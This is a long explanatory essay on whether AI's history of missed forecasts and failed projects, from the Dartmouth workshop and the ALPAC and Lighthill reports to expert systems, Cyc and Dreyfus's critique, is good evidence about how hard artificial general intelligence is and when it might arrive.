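# Past failures of AI as evidence about how hard AI is

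## The question and a short history of AI's setbacks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Since the 1950s, some AI researchers have aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Several of the field's founders expected to achieve this within a few decades but did not. Smaller goals, such as automatic translation, also took far longer than their sponsors had hoped. People who agree on these facts still disagree about what they imply for the future.

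Some people argue that AGI must be very hard, and is probably far off, because researchers have tried and failed to build it for about seventy years. Others reply that this only extrapolates past failures, and that attempts made with other methods on much weaker machines are a poor guide to present ones. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, encountered a slightly different pessimistic argument, that today's projections are probably too optimistic because the field has over-promised so often. This argument is about the people making forecasts, and it could hold even if AGI were fairly easy.

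### What "AI has failed" can mean

Part of the confusion arises because people use the word "failed" for at least three kinds of event. A project can miss its goal, as when a laboratory tries to build a translation program and produces one that nobody can use without an editor. A forecast can miss its date. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations, according to *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Or a method can reach a point where more work on it brings little improvement.

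These events support different conclusions. A missed date may only mean that the forecaster was rash. A stalled method is evidence against one route to the goal, but other routes may remain open. A project that misses its goal gives the most direct evidence of how hard the goal is, because it shows that the goal needed more people, money, machines or ideas than the project had. Most of the setbacks below combine all three, and some also involve a sponsor who stopped paying for its own reasons.

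### Dartmouth and the first programs

AI took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers.

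Most of the founders favoured the symbolic approach, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules and searches for a sequence of steps that leads to its goal. This worked on small problems but broke down on larger ones because of the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible plans of ten steps, and a computer twice as fast can look only about a third of a step further ahead. During the 1970s theorists showed that many of AI's central problems were "NP-complete" or worse, which means that nobody knows a method for them that stays fast in every case as the problem grows. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers could still make progress, but slowly, and with methods that worked only in some cases.

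### Machine translation and the report of 1966

Translation was the first large AI goal to lose its funding. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that produced readable English from a small set of simple, selected sentences. American defence, intelligence and science agencies then funded about a decade of work towards a program to translate foreign technical text, mostly Russian, into English as good as an American scientist's. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies on the results. ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

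The committee had good evidence for this. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its program's output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones. The American Institutes for Research had tested readers on Russian physics papers. Those who read raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Some programs could not determine which sense of a word the author meant, so a translated list of seeds used in a space experiment included "onion/bow". Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called this a semantic barrier. A machine would translate adequately only when it could understand the text, and nobody knew how to build one that could.

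The committee also had a nontechnical reason for cutting support. It found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. ALPAC wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. It still wanted the government to keep funding computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, as a science.

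Later accounts have oversimplified the episode. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and that the committee was right about the poor quality of the output. But he notes that the Georgetown project had already lost its funding after 1963, and that a group at the University of Texas continued until 1975. He also estimates that American research spending was closer to $12–13 million than to the $20 million ALPAC gave. He criticizes the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a demonstration built for a fixed set of sentences. Soon after the report appeared, Nelson (1967) listed only a few American institutions with translation projects, including Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

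### The Lighthill report and a disputed winter

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. He came from outside the field and spent two months on the survey, which opens Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He found respectable, if disappointing, results in two areas, the automation of particular tasks and the use of computers to model the brain and the mind. As the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts, he was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research, the work on robots and general problem-solvers that was supposed to join the two areas into one science.

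Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as the general cause of the disappointments, and said that in theorem proving it quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers. He also observed that the programs that did work, such as one that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, succeeded because their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Some respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence could be achieved in the 1980s. He advised checking how earlier predictions of this kind had turned out, an early use of the argument from repeated failure.

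The report may not have been a neutral judgement. Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that the council steered its direction beforehand, and that Lighthill's criticism followed from his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Communications of the ACM makes the stronger claim that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, thought that Lighthill's categories did not fit what AI researchers did. The report still had a severe effect on British AI. An editor's overview attached to it describes a loss of confidence among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

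Many histories therefore begin the first "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply, in about 1973 or 1974. Others disagree. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery also grew, from 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, according to Communications of the ACM.

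Both pictures can be right, since they describe different people. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA, soon renamed DARPA) from paying for work without direct military relevance. Any resulting slowdown hit hardest at a few famous laboratories, and their members later wrote many of the memoirs. Elsewhere the field was growing. Membership is a measure of interest, though, and a popular field can still be stuck. Muehlhauser found the histories agreed that by the early to mid 1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI was likely to be, whatever was happening to their budgets. (His term is HLMI, a close relative of AGI.)

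### The expert-system boom

Many researchers concluded from the 1970s that programs needed knowledge more than clever reasoning. Expert systems were programs that applied rules engineers had drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known, XCON, began with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into working computer configurations at the manufacturer DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and in 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Two years later DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose test cases included a self-driving vehicle. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that DARPA's plan assumed existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

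At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which self-driving vehicles would not work, AI start-ups would fail and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Much of this came true. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, amid wider budget cuts. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules in its software, an expense few firms could afford.

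Expert systems collapsed partly because their rules were expensive to keep up to date. Hype alone doesn't explain the collapse, since relational databases, which store data in linked tables, came to market at about the same time, also through start-ups with university connections and after similar doubts about whether they were practical, and they became standard. Muehlhauser concludes that this episode is less relevant to AGI than the earlier ones, because the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products.

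### Neural networks and large language models

Neural networks, the method that revived AI, had one of the worst records in the field. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives good answers. "Neuron nets" were already on the agenda for Dartmouth. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple networks could not do. Funding then dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that none had met with any success.

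A minority of researchers took up neural networks again in the 1980s, often under other names such as machine learning or pattern recognition. In the 2010s the approach returned as deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, and it has since become what most people mean by AI, as Communications of the ACM notes. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They can translate ordinary prose, which the projects of the 1960s failed to do. A method can therefore look like a failure for decades and then succeed. The two sides of the dispute disagree about several main points, one of which is whether neural networks had needed better ideas, more data or more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system).

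### How hard a goal is and when someone will reach it

The dispute also mixes up how hard AI is with when it will arrive. A goal's difficulty is how much it requires in ideas, labour, data and compute. Its arrival date also depends on how fast people supply these inputs. McCarthy separated the two in a 1977 remark quoted by Muehlhauser, saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

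Doug Lenat's Cyc, a project of the 1980s, shows how much the rate of effort matters. Lenat wanted to give a computer everyday knowledge by writing it down, fact by fact, until the system had enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years of work. Ten people would need 200 years, but a team that started with ten people and doubled every year would pass 2,000 person-years during its eighth year, even though the goal would be just as hard. A goal a hundred times easier, needing only 20 person-years, would take one person working half-time 40 years, and it would never be reached if nobody worked on it.

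Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, according to Communications of the ACM. By his own estimate, the work should then have taken about five years. His vision did not materialise, and the project's successor was still adding rules decades later. Lack of effort cannot explain this result, so it is a reason to think that the goal was harder than he supposed, or that it could not be reached with any number of hand-written facts.

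Machine translation after 1966 is a different case. The United States went twenty years without a useful general translator, but for most of that time the government paid hardly anyone to build one. Those years are much weaker evidence of how hard translation is than the funded decade before them.

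## The case that repeated failure predicts slow progress

The most common argument for expecting slow progress is based on the record of past predictions, not on a theory of intelligence. For about seventy years, people who build AI have promised AGI, or large steps towards it, and missed the dates they gave. The people who now promise AGI within a few years do the same kind of work, have similar reasons to be hopeful and rely on the same kind of judgement. Their promises will therefore probably fail too, and AGI is further away than they think.

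Sceptics still argue this way. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in a 2024 interview that his own research plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and probably much more. He has also advised people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have found the secret of AGI and promises to deliver it in ten years. In online debates in 2025, other sceptics pointed out that some of the best-known people forecasting AGI soon had made bold forecasts before that turned out wrong. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had expected AI to take over radiologists' work, and the many announcements that fully self-driving cars would soon be widespread.

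A poor forecasting record suggests that AGI is further off than insiders say only if their predicted dates have mostly been too early. If forecasts are merely unreliable, the right response is to take a wider range of dates seriously, both earlier and later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming", but concludes only that people should be cautious about betting heavily on any one path.

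AI researchers' forecasts might be consistently too optimistic, whatever the technology. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, describes these in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* as the only plausible large biases it knows of. The need for funding may add to them. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (quoted by Muehlhauser). None of these pressures depends on particular computers or methods, so they could persist as the technology changes. An outsider who cannot judge the technical claims could still allow for them, just as someone who has hired builders before adds a few months to the next builder's estimate.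 This is the most persuasive form of the argument from repeated failure, but it depends on what AI researchers actually said.

### What the early researchers promised

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many of the famous forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought it might take only a couple of decades of work. They were optimistic partly because some of them believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that the same principles would then work everywhere else.

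Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk.

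In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year when machines would be designing better machines and science would advance explosively. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His targets differed a little, but between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to about 1994.

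Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

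One of the most quoted forecasts is weaker evidence. In November 1970 Life magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that it described robot demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

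Minsky's denial doesn't show that he was cautious in 1970. He later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. McCarthy was already cautious before the 1977 remark about Einsteins and the Manhattan Project. By the spring of 1972 he was telling Donald Michie, the Edinburgh AI researcher, that the goal might take five years or five hundred.

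The other example is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". He added that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and changeable surroundings, and in some kinds of problem solving and some services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep doing the jobs where machines beat them by the smallest margin. That can happen even if machines can do every job, and Simon said that they would be technologically able to. The context shows that he didn't expect human work to disappear, but his claim about what machines could do was still wrong.

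Many of the founders' contemporaries did not share their optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, gave a sceptical picture of computers that McCarthy called almost completely false. Minsky said he would bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who did not claim to be a computer expert, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the Dartmouth workshop, said that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer that could be very hard to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI papers gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to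 write about it, so the surviving quotations could overstate how hopeful the field was.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. They had little to do with the boom in expert systems, which some leaders of the field were trying to restrain. Minsky and Roger Schank told Fortune in 1984 that the new products mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

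Researchers' failed forecasts of AGI up to the early 1990s come mostly from one period and from a few men who knew each other and shared the same ideas, so they are closer to a single mistake than to many independent ones. A sceptic can also cite machine translation in the 1950s, expert systems in the 1980s and self-driving cars more recently. These cases support the view that people who sell AI tend to exaggerate, but they involve particular products promised too early and show less about how experts judge the distance to AGI.

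A sceptic who accepts that insiders are biased still has to decide how much to correct for it. Simon's chess forecast is one of the few with a known outcome, and it took four times as long as he predicted. Good predicted a wait of 20 years, which had grown to at least 60 by 2019. Multiplying insiders' estimates by three or four would turn "five years" into fifteen or twenty. That is a serious delay, but a much weaker conclusion than that AGI is generations away. The right multiplier for AGI could be larger, because Good's wait had not ended by 2019, or smaller, because people remember these forecasts for failing so badly, so they may overstate the average error.

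### What computer scientists expected in 1972

A survey avoids some of this selection because it also includes people who would not have volunteered a forecast. The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972. Michie published the results, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected them to take more than 50 years.

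Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's survey put AGI 50 years away, while later surveys typically put it 30 to 40 years away. The respondents were therefore not promising AGI soon. She counts 63 answers to the question, while the best-known collection of forecasts has only eleven others from before 1980. If the survey and the famous quotations disagree about the mood of the time, the quotations are more likely to be unrepresentative.

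The survey has its own faults. It seems to have offered only five possible answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AGI in 35 years may have chosen 50. It apparently did not ask people how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

When Grace wrote in 2015, only about a quarter of the respondents had turned out to be wrong. The 50-year predictions expired in 2022, so about three in five respondents were wrong. Their record is still much better than Simon's or Good's. If AGI arrived in 2032, for example, the wait would be 60 years, compared with a median guess of 50, a small error for a forecast of that length.

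A sceptic can reply that researchers were sober when surveyed because by 1972 they had been through sixteen years of disappointment. That is probably right, but it also means that they changed their expectations when the evidence went against them, which makes a permanent bias less plausible.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

An old joke holds that AGI is always twenty years away. If forecasters gave the same answer every year, they could hardly be learning from the field's progress. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether they do, using a database that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one date, for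 instance by taking the middle of a range.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts, or 34 percent, put AGI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of 33 forecasts by non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting AGI, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

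They also tested a popular explanation called the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters expect AGI just in time to save them from death. The law failed the test, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts by people whose life expectancy they could estimate fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not say who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the forecast, and exactly 62 forecasts were labelled "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this label as meaning that the forecaster was an expert, when it meant that the forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and three others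 appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still repeated the original finding in 2025.

Armstrong then recounted the forecasts, grouping them by what the forecasters actually worked on. The table gives his results, which Grace published, and median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection.

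| Group | AGI in 10–25 years | AGI in more than 75 years | Median date in forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

People trying to build AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, as one would expect if optimists chose to work on it. AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and in about half the cases the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Both gaps fit the idea that the most vocal insiders are more optimistic than the rest. Neither proves the optimists wrong, since people who work on AGI might also know more about it. The samples are also tiny, with 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers since 2000.

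The data only partly support the joke. Forecasters in every group except "others" still show a clear tendency to name dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but about two thirds of all forecasts fall outside that window. Individual forecasters also change their minds. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

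A forecaster who keeps saying that AGI is 20 years away isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within 20 years is then 0.966^20, or about one half, so her median forecast is 20 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a decade later and she still thinks the yearly chance is 3.4 percent, she can give the same forecast without contradicting herself. A critic could argue that ten years of failure should have lowered her yearly estimate, but that is a different objection from saying that she made the number up.

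AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an invented example to show a subtler problem with Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between failed forecasts and all forecasts. In the example, equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 forecast AGI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all of the 10-year forecasts have failed, but only two thirds of the 20-year forecasts and one third of the 30-year ones have. The failed forecasts are therefore shorter on average than the full set, even though people forecast in the same way throughout. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed forecasts look just like the full set, so later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones, which undermines the conclusion Armstrong and Sotala drew from the similarity.

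AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 put AGI about equally far in the future, and that the small differences could easily be chance. But there were only six forecasts from before 1980, and all of them put AGI less than 30 years away, the median for all forecasts. If early forecasters had been like later ones, each forecast would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64. The earliest public forecasts were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, as Muehlhauser's reading of the histories also suggests.

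All of this work relies on one narrow collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added missing ones, and ended with 65 forecasts. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of these came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which paid for the search, had links to the mailing lists and had created the website that published most of the interviews. A search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different views. Many more forecasts were available, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

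### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Judging how badly insiders have done also requires scoring their forecasts, and few of them stated anything definite enough to score. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016, but because he said "may", the statement can never be false. Armstrong and Sotala had to turn remarks like this into dates, and the choice of method affects the results. If someone says that AGI will come within about 100 years, Armstrong and Sotala could record the midpoint, 50 years, while AI Impacts would record 100. The median date in the collection is 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's method and 2037 by one of the measures that AI Impacts prefers.

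Long-range forecasts are hard to evaluate in other fields too. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more in any field, but learned little. Many forecasts were too vague. A group in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might describe a chess computer, a program that can only pass IQ tests, or something close to AGI. Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were. If half of a person's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each one even odds but a bad one if they were 90 percent confident.

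Usually there is also no simple baseline for judging whether experts did badly, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight extension of the existing trend. Most organisers of long-range forecasting exercises had no plan to check the results, so participants had little reason to care about accuracy.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his study of expert political judgement. He gave experts questions with a fixed set of answers, which let him compare their forecasts with random guessing. But the study is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI, which often look decades ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. People sometimes cite the study to show that expert forecasts are worth little beyond five years, but Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined less with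 time than he had assumed.

Armstrong and Sotala give a better reason for distrusting such forecasts, one that doesn't depend on scoring them. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when tasks repeat, when they can break a problem into parts and when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI in 20 years has few of these advantages and may not learn whether they were right until late in their career. This is a good argument for wide uncertainty, but it gives no reason to expect all the errors to be optimistic. When experts have forecast smaller steps, their early and late errors have sometimes balanced. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that in one set of AI milestones, surveyed experts predicted six too early and six too late.

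### Whether today's promises resemble the old ones

Even if insiders' past forecasts were as bad as sceptics say, the argument still depends on today's promises being of the same kind, which a history of failure cannot establish alone. Inventors failed to build aeroplanes for decades before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Someone who looked at the record in 1900 could have listed many broken promises and concluded that the next would be broken too. Light bulbs and cheap steel also had long histories of unsuccessful attempts.

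Suppose people have tried and failed to build 100 technologies, 30 of which will succeed in the next twenty years. Learning that a particular one has failed before doesn't change its 30 percent chance, because all 100 have failed before. Its chance would change if we learned something that distinguishes the 30 from the 70, such as how close the latest attempt came or whether something that blocked earlier attempts has gone.

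The example also supports part of the sceptic's position. If 70 of the 100 will go on failing, a person who predicts failure every time will usually be correct. But someone can be right this often without knowing when success will come. Anyone who said each year that nobody would build a working aeroplane that year was right every time until 1903, and nobody could have used that record to tell when it would end. The same is true of someone who has said since the 1950s that AGI would not arrive in the next few years.

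People who expect AGI soon usually argue that the obstacles have changed. Computers are much faster. In 1961, Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Researchers have also moved from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data. Investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than in any earlier boom. Customers already pay for what the systems do, whereas the programs of the 1960s were mostly demonstrations.

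Sceptics reasonably reply that every generation has said its own conditions were new. When McCarthy argued with Pierce in 1961, he called Pierce's picture "static" because it relied on the computers of the day and on partly obsolete practices. McCarthy was right that computers would improve enormously, but AGI still did not arrive in his lifetime. DARPA's planners made a similar bet on better hardware in 1983. Paying customers were not enough either. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, shortly before the market for expert systems collapsed.

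This reply shows that a change in conditions is not enough, but it does not show that all changes are equally irrelevant. A claim that was false in one decade can be true in the next. Aircraft builders who said around 1900 that engines had become light enough were repeating a claim that others had made too soon, and the way to check it was to weigh the engines. The equivalent check for AI is to ask what stopped earlier projects and whether it would stop the present ones.

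Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between goals that need "grind", meaning a lot of work of a known kind, and goals that need new insights. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but hardly anyone tries to predict when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture, because nobody knows how long a new insight will take. Many forecasters have treated AGI as entirely a matter of grind by assuming it would follow once computers reached some level, such as the estimated power of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that these forecasters often gave no argument that new insights were unnecessary.

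The failures of early AI projects are still relevant, even though computers are much faster, if those projects failed because nobody understood how to produce general intelligence and nobody understands it now. If weak computers were the cause, the failures are only weak evidence about projects that have enough computing power.

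## Reasons to think AI is hard that do not rest on its record

Many sceptics would expect slow progress even if nobody had ever tried to build AGI. Their arguments rest on what human thinking involves, the mathematics of learning, or what today's systems still cannot do. People who expect AGI soon sometimes dismiss these arguments as extrapolation from past failures. One way to test that claim is to ask whether an argument would be just as strong without the failed AI projects and forecasts. If it would, it is not an extrapolation from them, and although it may still be wrong, its opponents have to address its actual premises.

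### What Dreyfus thought computers lacked

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later review of his forecast, calls the paper "famously combative".

Part of Dreyfus's case rests on AI's record. He found quick early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation. For example, a chess program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Without this history, he would have had little reason to suggest that programs were already close to their limit.

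In the rest of the paper, Dreyfus argued that human thinking relies on three abilities that the programs of his time lacked. One is the ability to use information without attending to it. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's studies noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves one by one. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider well under 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by searching every possibility. Dreyfus concluded that the rest of the board had stayed at the edge of the player's attention, which he called fringe consciousness, and had made one area look worth examining.

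People can also tell what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised a program that planned proofs in logic, but they had first sorted its twelve operations themselves, into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, "The box was in the pen" must refer to a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. A programmer could add the sizes of boxes and pens, but the next sentence would need a different fact, and the facts people know have no clear limit. Dreyfus added that people make language only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" might mean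 one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

He did not think that better rules would solve these problems. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and a program that ignored them would sometimes lose to an intelligent person. The programmer could write another program to choose the relevant facts, but that program would need its own way of telling what was relevant, and so on without end. This argument does not depend on how well past AI programs performed.

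Dreyfus used it to sort intelligent activities into four areas and to say what digital computers could achieve in each.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, memorising nonsense syllables | Success | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Success | Computers can play both without losing |
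| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Limited success | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016 |
| Non-formal activities | Natural translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Neural networks do all three, with some errors |

His claims about hand-written rules have held up well, as the fates of expert systems and Cyc suggest, but his claims about computers in general have not. He wrote that machines capable of the non-formal activities "could not be digital computers". Language models run on digital computers, and they correctly interpret the sentence about the box in the pen.

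Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a digital computer could use only information that someone had divided into separate, unambiguous facts. When a computer runs a neural network, each step of arithmetic is exact, but no single number has to represent the size of a playpen. Training spreads such knowledge over many connection strengths, and the surrounding words affect how the network interprets "pen", so nobody has to list the relevant facts in advance.

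He came close to seeing this possibility. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. But he thought this was impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Neural networks avoid both problems, since they are much simpler than the brain and learn from examples instead of copying its chemistry.

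Deep learning supports Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI, because researchers made progress on language and vision after they gave up explicit rules. It does not support his claim that the non-formal activities needed an entirely different kind of computer. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later distinguished the symbolic school, which used logic and treated minds and computers as systems of symbols, from a school that used statistics and saw itself as an idealised neuroscience.

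In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert mocked a later argument by Dreyfus that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people. Papert's more important objection was that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. The same objection applies to Bar-Hillel's claim about imaginable programs. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel had good reasons to reject the methods they knew about, but those reasons could not rule out methods nobody had yet developed.

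### The first-step fallacy

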